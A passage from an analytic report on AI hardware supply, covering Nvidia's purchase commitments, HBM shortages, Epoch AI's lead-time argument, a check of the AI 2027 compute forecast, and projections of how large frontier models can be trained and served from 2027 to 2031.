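The $203 billion for fiscal 2028 is about what Nvidia would need to meet its sales forecast. In August it expected revenue to grow by about 70% that year, and it raised the forecast in November. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue, including its forecast for the current quarter, comes to about $424 billion, and 70% growth would bring that to $720 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Kress expects, the products sold would cost $194 billion to $202 billion to produce. The match is approximate because Nvidia buys some parts in one year for products it sells in the next.

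Supply seems to have determined the 70%. Nvidia's customers were forecasting that their demand would double, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Huang said demand was "much greater than 70%" but that supply allowed Nvidia to deliver 70% with confidence.

The commitments are good evidence that Nvidia expects to sell far more hardware in 2027 and has a claim on the parts, but much weaker evidence of how many GPUs it will deliver. Memory prices have risen more than Nvidia expected, and Kress said they would rise further, so part of the increase in commitments covers higher prices rather than more memory. A supplier can also fail to make enough usable parts after signing a contract, as Nomura said was happening with HBM4 for Rubin.

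Nvidia's contracts may also reserve memory that AMD, Google or Amazon would otherwise have bought, which would raise Nvidia's deliveries but not the world's total computing capacity. The contracts increase that total only if they lead memory makers to expand production, and factories started in 2026 will mostly add supply after 2027.

Nvidia can also misjudge demand. Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* notes that the company's auditor, PwC, singled out its inventory and purchase commitments as especially difficult to judge, because their value depends on management's assumptions about future sales. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments after new American export rules stopped it from selling the H20 to China. The loss was large against commitments of around $30 billion at the time, but it came from a policy change rather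 than a general fall in demand.

Nvidia's commitments fall sharply after fiscal 2029. If Feynman arrives in the second half of 2028, most of its sales will come in fiscal 2030 or later, for which Nvidia had committed only about $26 billion. The contracts therefore provide very little information about how many Feynman GPUs Nvidia will be able to make.

Customers also have to provide buildings and power. At Blackwell's and Rubin's power per GPU, the two million GPUs Amazon ordered need about 4 to 7 GW of IT power. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease payments for a campus SB Energy is developing in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years and fill it almost entirely with Nvidia hardware, up to about 4.25 GW across nine buildings. Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in fiscal 2029, 18 to 29 months after the agreement.

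### Epoch AI's argument that growth will slow

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that projects like the one in Ohio would slow the growth of computing power. A company could in theory order a thousand times as much hardware at once, but nobody knows whether the investment would pay off. Investors therefore prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and look at the returns before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

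| Main constraint | One developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
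| Building a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That is four tenfold increases, which gives Epoch AI's rule of about one extra year for each. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

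The five-year delay assumes that the extra time accumulates from step to step. OpenAI would have to expand about 67-fold to reach a trillion dollars, which is less than two factors of ten. If each factor of ten added only one year, the delay would be about two years. Epoch AI was also unsure of the rule. Near the end of the essay, it wrote that the increase might plausibly be four months per factor of ten rather than eight months, although its main estimate had been a year.

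The argument applies to a developer's total stock of compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could devote a larger share of their compute to training.

### Why growth has held up so far

Long lead times slow growth much less if companies start new projects before earlier ones finish. If a company starts building a factory every year and each takes five years, one still opens every year after the first is finished. Lead times then make it harder to react to surprises, but they do not by themselves reduce the growth rate.

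Companies have been ordering well ahead. Anthropic has leased far more capacity than it can yet use. OpenAI agreed to lease the Ohio campus before anyone could know how much its first buildings would earn, and Nvidia more than doubled its commitments for fiscal 2028 in a single quarter. Investors seem more willing to pay for several steps at once than Epoch AI expected.

Epoch AI wrote that developers can shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have funding and by building a large campus in phases. It gave the first Colossus as an example of a fast build. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now thinks Hyperion could help restore the trend for the largest site around the end of 2027.

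The essay barely covers the limit that now seems most important, since its table includes chip factories and power plants but not HBM or packaging. Memory makers need about as long as a logic foundry to expand, so the memory shortage fits the general idea that large orders run into suppliers that are slow to expand. But the shortage affects all of Nvidia's customers together, whatever the size of their projects.

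Growth has slowed since 2023, though not in the way the essay predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between Blackwell and Rubin. If lead times were already slowing the industry, the growth rate should have kept falling as projects grew from thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands.

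Some of the latest growth also comes from outside Nvidia. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second-quarter total, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPUs. The record for the largest single site has also kept doubling every seven months so far.

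Most of the capacity that opened by late 2026 came from projects of $3 billion to $60 billion, which should take one to three years according to Epoch AI's table. Projects of several hundred billion dollars will not finish before 2028, so it is too early to say whether they will slow the industry.

### Checking AI 2027's compute forecast

In April 2025, Dean made a forecast that can be checked sooner. He predicted that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying the 1.65-fold annual growth in chip area by a 1.35-fold annual improvement in performance per unit of area.

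Epoch AI later fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that capacity had grown much faster, at 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, so even the low end was above Dean's rate.

Yet Dean's totals have been quite accurate. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted over 15 million in early January 2026, according to The Decoder. Dean's growth rate was too low, but he seems to have started from too high a number, which partly offset the error. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's count implies about 4.5 million if the stock grew 3.3 times a year. Some of the difference may come from chips that Dean included but Epoch AI's database does not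 cover.

The growth rate of 3.3 times a year is out of date for forecasting because it includes the rush of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents, that gives about 39 million in late 2026, close to Dean's forecast of 40 million.

| End of year | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Estimate from later data |
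|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | Over 15 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 39 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 92–106 million |

The 2027 estimate starts from Nvidia's 70% revenue growth. Rubin offers about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as Blackwell, based on the estimates used for its first quarter of sales. If Rubin's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about 14% in fiscal 2027 to three quarters in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would sell 2.2 to 2.8 times as much computing capacity as the year before. If other designers grew equally fast, the world would add 53 to 67 million H100-equivalents in 2027, compared with about 24 million in 2026. Higher prices would reduce these numbers, and another delay to Rubin would push some of the capacity into 2028.

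The range for 2030 is much wider. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With his 1.35-fold yearly improvement in the chips, new capacity would then grow about 1.7 times a year, and the world's stock would reach roughly 660 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. If new capacity instead kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach about 1.6 billion.

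The higher figure looks implausible because of the electricity it would need. Dean forecasts that new hardware in 2027 will use 550 watts of data-centre power per H100-equivalent, and this number falls by about a fifth each year. On that trend, the faster path needs around 530 GW in 2030, two fifths of the total generating capacity he projects for the United States in 2027. The slower path needs about 250 GW, still four times his estimate for AI worldwide at the end of 2027. The present growth rate can probably last through 2027 with the memory Nvidia has already ordered, but it would be very hard to sustain until 2030.

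## What size of model could be served broadly, 2027 to 2031

The commentator behind the pipeline formula used for Hopper and Blackwell also projects that the largest models will grow from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. The projection assumes that Nvidia's Kyber rack arrives on its original schedule with four-die GPUs. With the hardware that analysts now expect, operators should still be able to serve the model projected for 2027, but the one for 2028 would run at little more than half the intended speed.

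### Two limits for each year

For each year, the projection compares the largest model that can give each user 80 tokens a second (the serving bound) with the size that makes the best use of a developer's training compute. The serving bound again assumes that 4-bit weights fill half of the HBM and that multi-token prediction triples the speed. The table gives parameters in trillions.

| Year | Serving hardware | Serving bound | Power used for pretraining | Training operations | Active parameters | Total size that training supports |
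|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | GB200 or GB300 racks | 20–27 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2027 | 4 Rubin racks | 83 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 4 Kyber racks with Rubin Ultra | 442 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 |
| 2029 | 3 Feynman systems | 1,700 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 |
| 2030 | 4 second-year Feynman systems | 2,900 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 |
| 2031 | At least as good as in 2030 | 2,900 or more | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 |

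In every row the serving bound is larger than the model, so training compute sets the limit.

The bound for 2027 is four times that of a GB300 rack. A Rubin rack has the same amount of memory, but its GPUs read that memory faster. At the 22 terabytes a second Nvidia first promised, a Rubin GPU reads its 288 GB in 13 milliseconds (ms), compared with 36 ms for a GB300, so the pipeline can be four racks long instead of one.

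Nvidia has since lowered that speed to 19.2 terabytes a second, changing its product page in early September 2026 without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Reading the full memory now takes 15 ms, so a pass through four racks takes (4 + 1) × 15/2 = 37.5 ms, which is exactly the time allowed and leaves none for arithmetic or networking. Assuming three racks would be safer, and would lower the bound to 62 trillion. The 30-trillion model still fits easily, because two racks can serve it at up to 133 tokens a second.

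The Feynman figures are much more speculative. They are based on the assumption that each system will link eight Kyber racks and have 590 TB of HBM in the first year and 740 TB in the second. The second-year version would probably need a type of memory that is not expected before 2029.

### From gigawatts to parameters

The model sizes depend on a chain of assumptions:

1. **Power.** Each leading developer has 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026, 10 GW a year later, then 17, 28 and finally 40 GW at the end of 2030. It uses a quarter to a third of this for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
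2. **Operations.** The chips run for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.
3. **Tokens per parameter.** The best ratio is 120 training tokens for each active parameter at a sparsity of 8, and 240 at a sparsity of 30. The projection uses a sparsity of 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028, when it expects Kyber racks to have room for the extra parameters.
4. **Data.** Developers have 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of it text. If a model needs more, they split the shortfall equally between repeating the data and adding active parameters.

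For 2028, the first three steps give 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the available data. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the developer trains a model with 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion, and goes through the available data 2.1 times. Multiplying the active parameters by the sparsity of 30 gives 240 trillion total parameters.

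The increase from 10 to 240 trillion total parameters therefore overstates the progress in training. Compute grows 15-fold, which nearly triples the ideal number of active parameters. The shortage of data then doubles that number, and higher sparsity almost quadruples the total. The commentator estimates that the 2028 model would have perhaps 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model, meaning that the older design would need 20 times the 2026 model's compute to match it.

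The power assumption for 2027 looks sound. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 both passed 1 GW of IT power in autumn 2026. Dean independently expected the leading developer to be using about 10 GW by December 2027, and SpaceX plans to have more than that.

Using 3 GW for a single training run by early 2028 will be harder. That much power would run GB200s equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s, twice what Colossus 2 should have in early 2027. A developer would have to link several sites or train for longer. If it could do only half the operations, the ideal model would have about 140 trillion parameters. The ideal size falls faster than the square root of compute here because a smaller run is also less short of data.

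### Is one year long enough?

The projection assumes that enough of a new system is running one year after its release. Whether this is realistic depends on what counts as the release. Nvidia had delivered about a gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs twelve months after their launch, but they did not make up most of its installed stock for another four to six months. Both happened within nine months of Blackwell's first shipments. Rubin deliveries reached a gigawatt within about four and a half months of the first shipment.

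One year from first shipment is therefore long enough for the hardware, at least if the rack is already familiar. For Rubin, that year ends in August 2027, so the higher bound would apply only to the last months of 2027.

Models have taken longer than hardware. Claude Fable 5 came out about 18 months after the first Blackwell shipments, and OpenAI's Astra came out 21 months after them. A shortage of racks probably wasn't the main reason.

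If the lag is 18 months, Rubin's bound applies from February 2028. Kyber's would apply from the first half of 2029 on its original schedule, and Feynman's from the first half of 2030. All three dates are too late for the years the projection assigns to these bounds. The 2027 model would have to run on Blackwell, which is just possible if its weights fill three quarters of a GB300 rack's memory. The 2028 and 2029 models would be too large for the hardware in service.

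### Rubin Ultra with less memory

Kyber's reported delay to 2028 has a similar effect, and Rubin Ultra may also be smaller than planned. Nvidia originally announced 1 TB of HBM for each four-die GPU, in 16 stacks. The projection assumes 12 layers of memory chips per stack instead of 16, which gives 768 GB. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* attributes the reported cancellation of the four-die version to packaging problems.

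A two-die GPU would have 384 GB, half of the projection's 768 GB. Nvidia has not confirmed this figure, and recent reports suggest less. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cited a report in The Information that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 and 256 GB because it feared a shortage of HBM. Some of these versions used HBM4, the type in the current Rubin, instead of the newer HBM4E. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, then reported that Nvidia was moving from 12 layers per stack to eight.

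These reports are consistent, because eight stacks of eight layers hold 192 GB with HBM4's 3 GB memory chips and 256 GB with the 4 GB chips expected for HBM4E. The 384 GB version now looks like the upper end of the range.

The next table gives the pipeline formula's result for each configuration, assuming HBM4E reads a 12-layer stack in 13 ms and HBM4 keeps Rubin's current speed.

| Rubin Ultra configuration | HBM per rack | Racks in the pipeline | Bound at 80 tokens/s | Speed of a 240-trillion model |
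|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original projection: 144 GPUs, 768 GB each | 111 TB | 4 | 442 trillion | 115 tokens/s |
| 144 GPUs, 384 GB | 55 TB | 4 | 221 trillion | 77 tokens/s |
| 72 GPUs, 384 GB | 28 TB | 4 | 111 trillion | 46 tokens/s |
| 72 GPUs, 256 GB (HBM4E) | 18 TB | 7 | 129 trillion | 46 tokens/s |
| 72 GPUs, 192 GB (HBM4) | 14 TB | 6 | 83 trillion | 32 tokens/s |

With 144 two-die GPUs per rack, the 2028 model misses the target by less than the estimate's margin of error. If racks stayed at 72 GPUs, the shortfall would be significant and serving hardware would again be the limit, though the model could still serve text slowly.

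Cutting the number of layers in each memory stack lowers the bound surprisingly little. A shorter stack at the same speed takes less time to read, so more racks fit into the pipeline. Going from HBM4E to HBM4 lowers the bound more because each stack is slower. Operators would still need more racks to make up for the missing memory. At 256 GB, one copy of the 240-trillion-parameter model needs 14 racks instead of nine and has room for about the same number of users. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, expects that customers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

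KP argues in *黃仁勳藉一場大缺貨改寫比賽規則 記憶體廠紅利沒預期那麼高了* that putting less memory in each GPU is a sensible response to the shortage. The memory for one 1 TB GPU would supply about five GPUs with 192 GB each, and customers need computing power most. But if the smaller GPU has two dies instead of four, the same memory would supply only about 2.7 times as many dies. Low-memory versions may also be a temporary measure for early 2027.

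KP adds that links between 576 GPUs would still provide a shared memory pool of over 100 TB. The arithmetic is right, and the pool would match the Kyber rack's in the original projection. But SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's 576-GPU system to arrive late or in small numbers. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Taiwanese suppliers thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or market position. They may be right about sales, but the largest models need bigger scale-up systems as well as more chips.

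### Combining the delays

The table below combines the longer lag with the Kyber delay. In the late-Kyber case, 72-GPU racks with 384 GB Rubin Ultras ship in late 2027, Kyber racks with 144 of the same GPUs ship in 2028, and the linked Feynman systems slip by a year to 2029. The 2029 date is a guess, since Nvidia still lists Feynman for 2028. Bounds in bold are smaller than the model that training supports, and all sizes are in trillions of parameters.

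| Year | Model size | Kyber on time, 12-month lag | Kyber on time, 18-month lag | Kyber late, 12-month lag | Kyber late, 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 | 83 | **20–27** | 83 | **20–27** |
| 2028 | 240 | 442 | **83** | **111** | **83** |
| 2029 | 650 | 1,700 | **442** | **221** | **111** |
| 2030 | 790 | 2,900 | 1,700 | 1,700 | **221** |
| 2031 | 1,400 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 1,700 |

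Either delay alone makes serving hardware the main limit in 2028 and 2029, and both together keep it the main limit through 2030. Serving at 8 bits instead of 4 would halve every bound on model size, and then even an on-time Kyber could not quite serve the 2028 model.

### How much sparsity developers will want

A developer facing a serving limit in 2028 could build a less sparse model. With the same training budget and a sparsity of 8, the projection's rules give a model with 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which four Rubin racks can serve.

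By the commentator's figures, a sparsity of 8 makes training three times as effective as it is for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and a sparsity of 30 makes it six times as effective. Dropping from 30 to 8 would therefore reduce a developer's effective compute by about half. In the projection, training compute grows nearly fourfold a year between 2026 and 2028, so this would set the developer back by about six months. Kyber's delay therefore affects models' capabilities much less than their parameter counts.

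Whether a sparsity of 30 is desirable is also disputed. Research on smaller models suggests that more sparsity keeps helping if data is unlimited. One critic considers this trivial, because with infinite data a model could become a giant table of questions and answers. Sparser models also need more tokens per active parameter, so they gain less when data is scarce.

Chinese developers already train very sparse models, but the commentator attributes this to limited compute and small servers. They can fit about a trillion parameters on an eight-GPU server, but lack the compute to train or run a model with many of them active. For a given total, more active parameters generally make a better model, so American developers with more compute may choose less sparsity.

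### The ratio of data to parameters

Another critic argues that the commentator's projection uses the wrong scaling law, the formula that relates a model's size and data to its performance. The commentator assumes that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as compute grows. Under a newer formula called Farseer, this ratio rises with compute, which favours smaller models trained on more data.

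Farseer's experiments provide some support for this. The older type of formula explains 99.17% of the variation in their results, but the remaining errors follow a pattern, so the true relationship may be more complicated. But Farseer has nine adjustable parameters and the older formula has five, which makes Farseer easier to fit. Its experiments used at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, and the 2028 model would use nearly seven million times as many. The commentator considers a stable ratio more likely over a range that large.

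The dispute has little effect on the projected sizes after 2027. A higher ratio calls for fewer active parameters, but it also worsens the data shortage, which the projection offsets by adding parameters. Doubling the ratio to 480 would shrink the 2028 model by only 16%, to about 200 trillion parameters.

The supply of data matters more. The 2028 model would need about 170 trillion parameters with 400 trillion unique tokens, but only 112 trillion with unlimited data, which is almost exactly what four 72-GPU racks with 384 GB Rubin Ultras can serve. Developers may have more data than the projection assumes, for example from video or from customers' coding sessions. But models seem to learn less from a token of code than from a token of ordinary language, and nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have.

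### TPUs and AMD's racks

The News International reported that SemiAnalysis thought the Kyber delay might give Google and AMD a chance to overtake Nvidia in the largest systems. The commentator had previously expected Google's Ironwood TPUs to serve 30-trillion-parameter models to many users by late 2026 or early 2027, and Nvidia's hardware to do so only in late 2028 or 2029. The new projection moves Nvidia's date up to 2027, which removes most of Google's lead at that size.

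Ironwood has enough memory for the larger models too. A slice of 1,152 chips, an eighth of a full pod, has 221 TB of HBM and could hold the 240-trillion-parameter model in 4 bits with 100 TB to spare. Reading all of that memory would take 26 ms, well within the limit.

The difficulty is the network, because each chip in a slice that size can send only about 67 gigabytes a second to all the others. By the same rough formula used for DeepSeek's servers, moving tokens between experts would take about 160 ms per pass. To meet the target speed, an operator would have to process about a fifth as many tokens at a time, which would make each token much more expensive. Google's TPU 8i may do better because it has shorter paths between chips. For the 30-trillion model, halving the number of tokens processed at a time would be enough to meet the target, even on Ironwood.

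Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* lists AMD's Helios rack with 31 TB of HBM and 1,670 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 20.7 TB and 1,400 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin rack. Three Helios racks could serve 93 trillion parameters at the target speed, slightly more than four Rubin racks could. AMD's next systems should connect up to 256 accelerators. If each accelerator has at least as much memory as today's, one system would match the Kyber rack in the original projection. But Helios had only begun to reach customers in late 2026, and Hardwareluxx doubts that better specifications will be enough to overcome Nvidia's lead in software.

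### How many users a gigawatt can serve

Serving a model broadly takes enough power as well as racks that can hold it. A model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic for every token, so the same power serves fewer people.

The estimates below assume that GPUs reach 40% of their peak 4-bit speed. They ignore the time spent generating text and apply mainly to input tokens, which make up most of the traffic. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, input made up 98% of the tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column assumes that each user needs an average of 100 tokens a second around the clock, or nearly 9 million a day, which would be heavy use, such as by a programmer with several AI agents.

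| Model | Active parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second per GW | Heavy users per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 trillion | GB200 | 740 million | 7.4 million |
| 2027 | 3.8 trillion | Rubin | 530 million | 5.3 million |
| 2028 | 7.9 trillion | Rubin | 260 million | 2.6 million |
| 2031 | 48 trillion | Feynman | 50 million | 0.5 million |

The Feynman row rests on a guess about the chip's speed and power. If that guess is roughly right, the number of users per gigawatt falls about 14-fold between 2026 and 2031. In the projection, a developer's power grows 20- to 40-fold, from 1–2 GW at the start of 2026 to 40 GW at the end of 2030. If the same share of its power goes to serving, the developer could serve its largest model to only about twice as many heavy users, because most of the new capacity would go toward making the model larger.

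The cost of generating text also rises, but more slowly, because it depends heavily on the size of the KV cache, which grows with the model's width. A model with six times as many active parameters would need about 2.5 times as much memory for each token in the cache.

### What the 2028 model might cost

The commentator estimates a price of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens for the 240-trillion-parameter model. He or she starts from Claude Fable 5's original prices of $10 and $50, and assumes that Fable 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters.

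The 2028 model requires six times as much arithmetic. Rubin performs 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per die as the GB200, but each die costs about 1.9 times as much to run because it uses more power and the data centre is more expensive to build. The cost of arithmetic therefore falls by a factor of 1.8, so six times the work raises the price by a factor of 3.3. The commentator keeps the usual fivefold markup for output.

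The hardware costs are plausible, since a Rubin rack costs roughly twice as much as a GB200 rack. The starting price is the weak point because Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5. The company has also cut the price of this class of model to $8 and $40, which would lower the estimate for 2028 to about $26 and $132. The commentator thinks even the original price includes a gross margin of over 70%, so competition could push prices down further.

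Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-4.5 were similarly expensive, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations and OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API. A model at $33 and $165 would probably reach businesses through an API first, since Anthropic's $20 plan does not even include Fable.

### Forecasts of smaller models

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* starts higher than the commentator's projection but falls while the projection rises. He expected the largest models to have about 10 trillion active parameters in early 2027, compared with 3.8 trillion in the projection. He expected the most capable model to have 2 trillion by the end of that year. His figures are "dense-equivalent", so each sparse model is counted as a dense model that would cost as much to run. This makes them a poor guide to total parameters.

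Dean's larger starting figure comes mostly from a bigger training run. He expected a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations to finish by March 2027, about a year earlier than in the commentator's projection. After that, he thought the leading developer would start no more large pretraining runs and would spend over 90% of its training compute on improving the model it already had. AI systems would do much of the research and find ways to fit the same abilities into smaller models. This last step depends on the extremely fast progress in the *AI 2027* scenario, and Dean calls his forecast of how developers use their compute a best guess.

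He also calculated how much faster an operator could run a model by serving fewer users. With 1,000 hypothetical AI chips, each with 17.8 TB of HBM, it could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. A developer that needs very fast AI researchers for its own work may therefore have little capacity left for the public, whatever the size of its model.

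Developers could also choose smaller models for more ordinary reasons. Epoch AI found that demand for serving had already pushed them towards smaller models after GPT-4. One critic of the projection pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, performed almost as well as an earlier Qwen model with 235 billion, and that MiniMax's newer model was also smaller than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, appears to have more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, although the same critic had suspected that V4 would be smaller.

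Better training lets a small model match last year's large one, but the same methods usually improve large models as well. Whether large models are served broadly therefore depends on whether customers will pay several times as much for the difference in quality. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, could also change the best size. If developers use most of their training compute for it, a model has to generate a great deal of text during training, and a smaller model can practise more on the same hardware. Researchers have not published a reliable rule for the best model size under those conditions, so the projection is based on pretraining alone.
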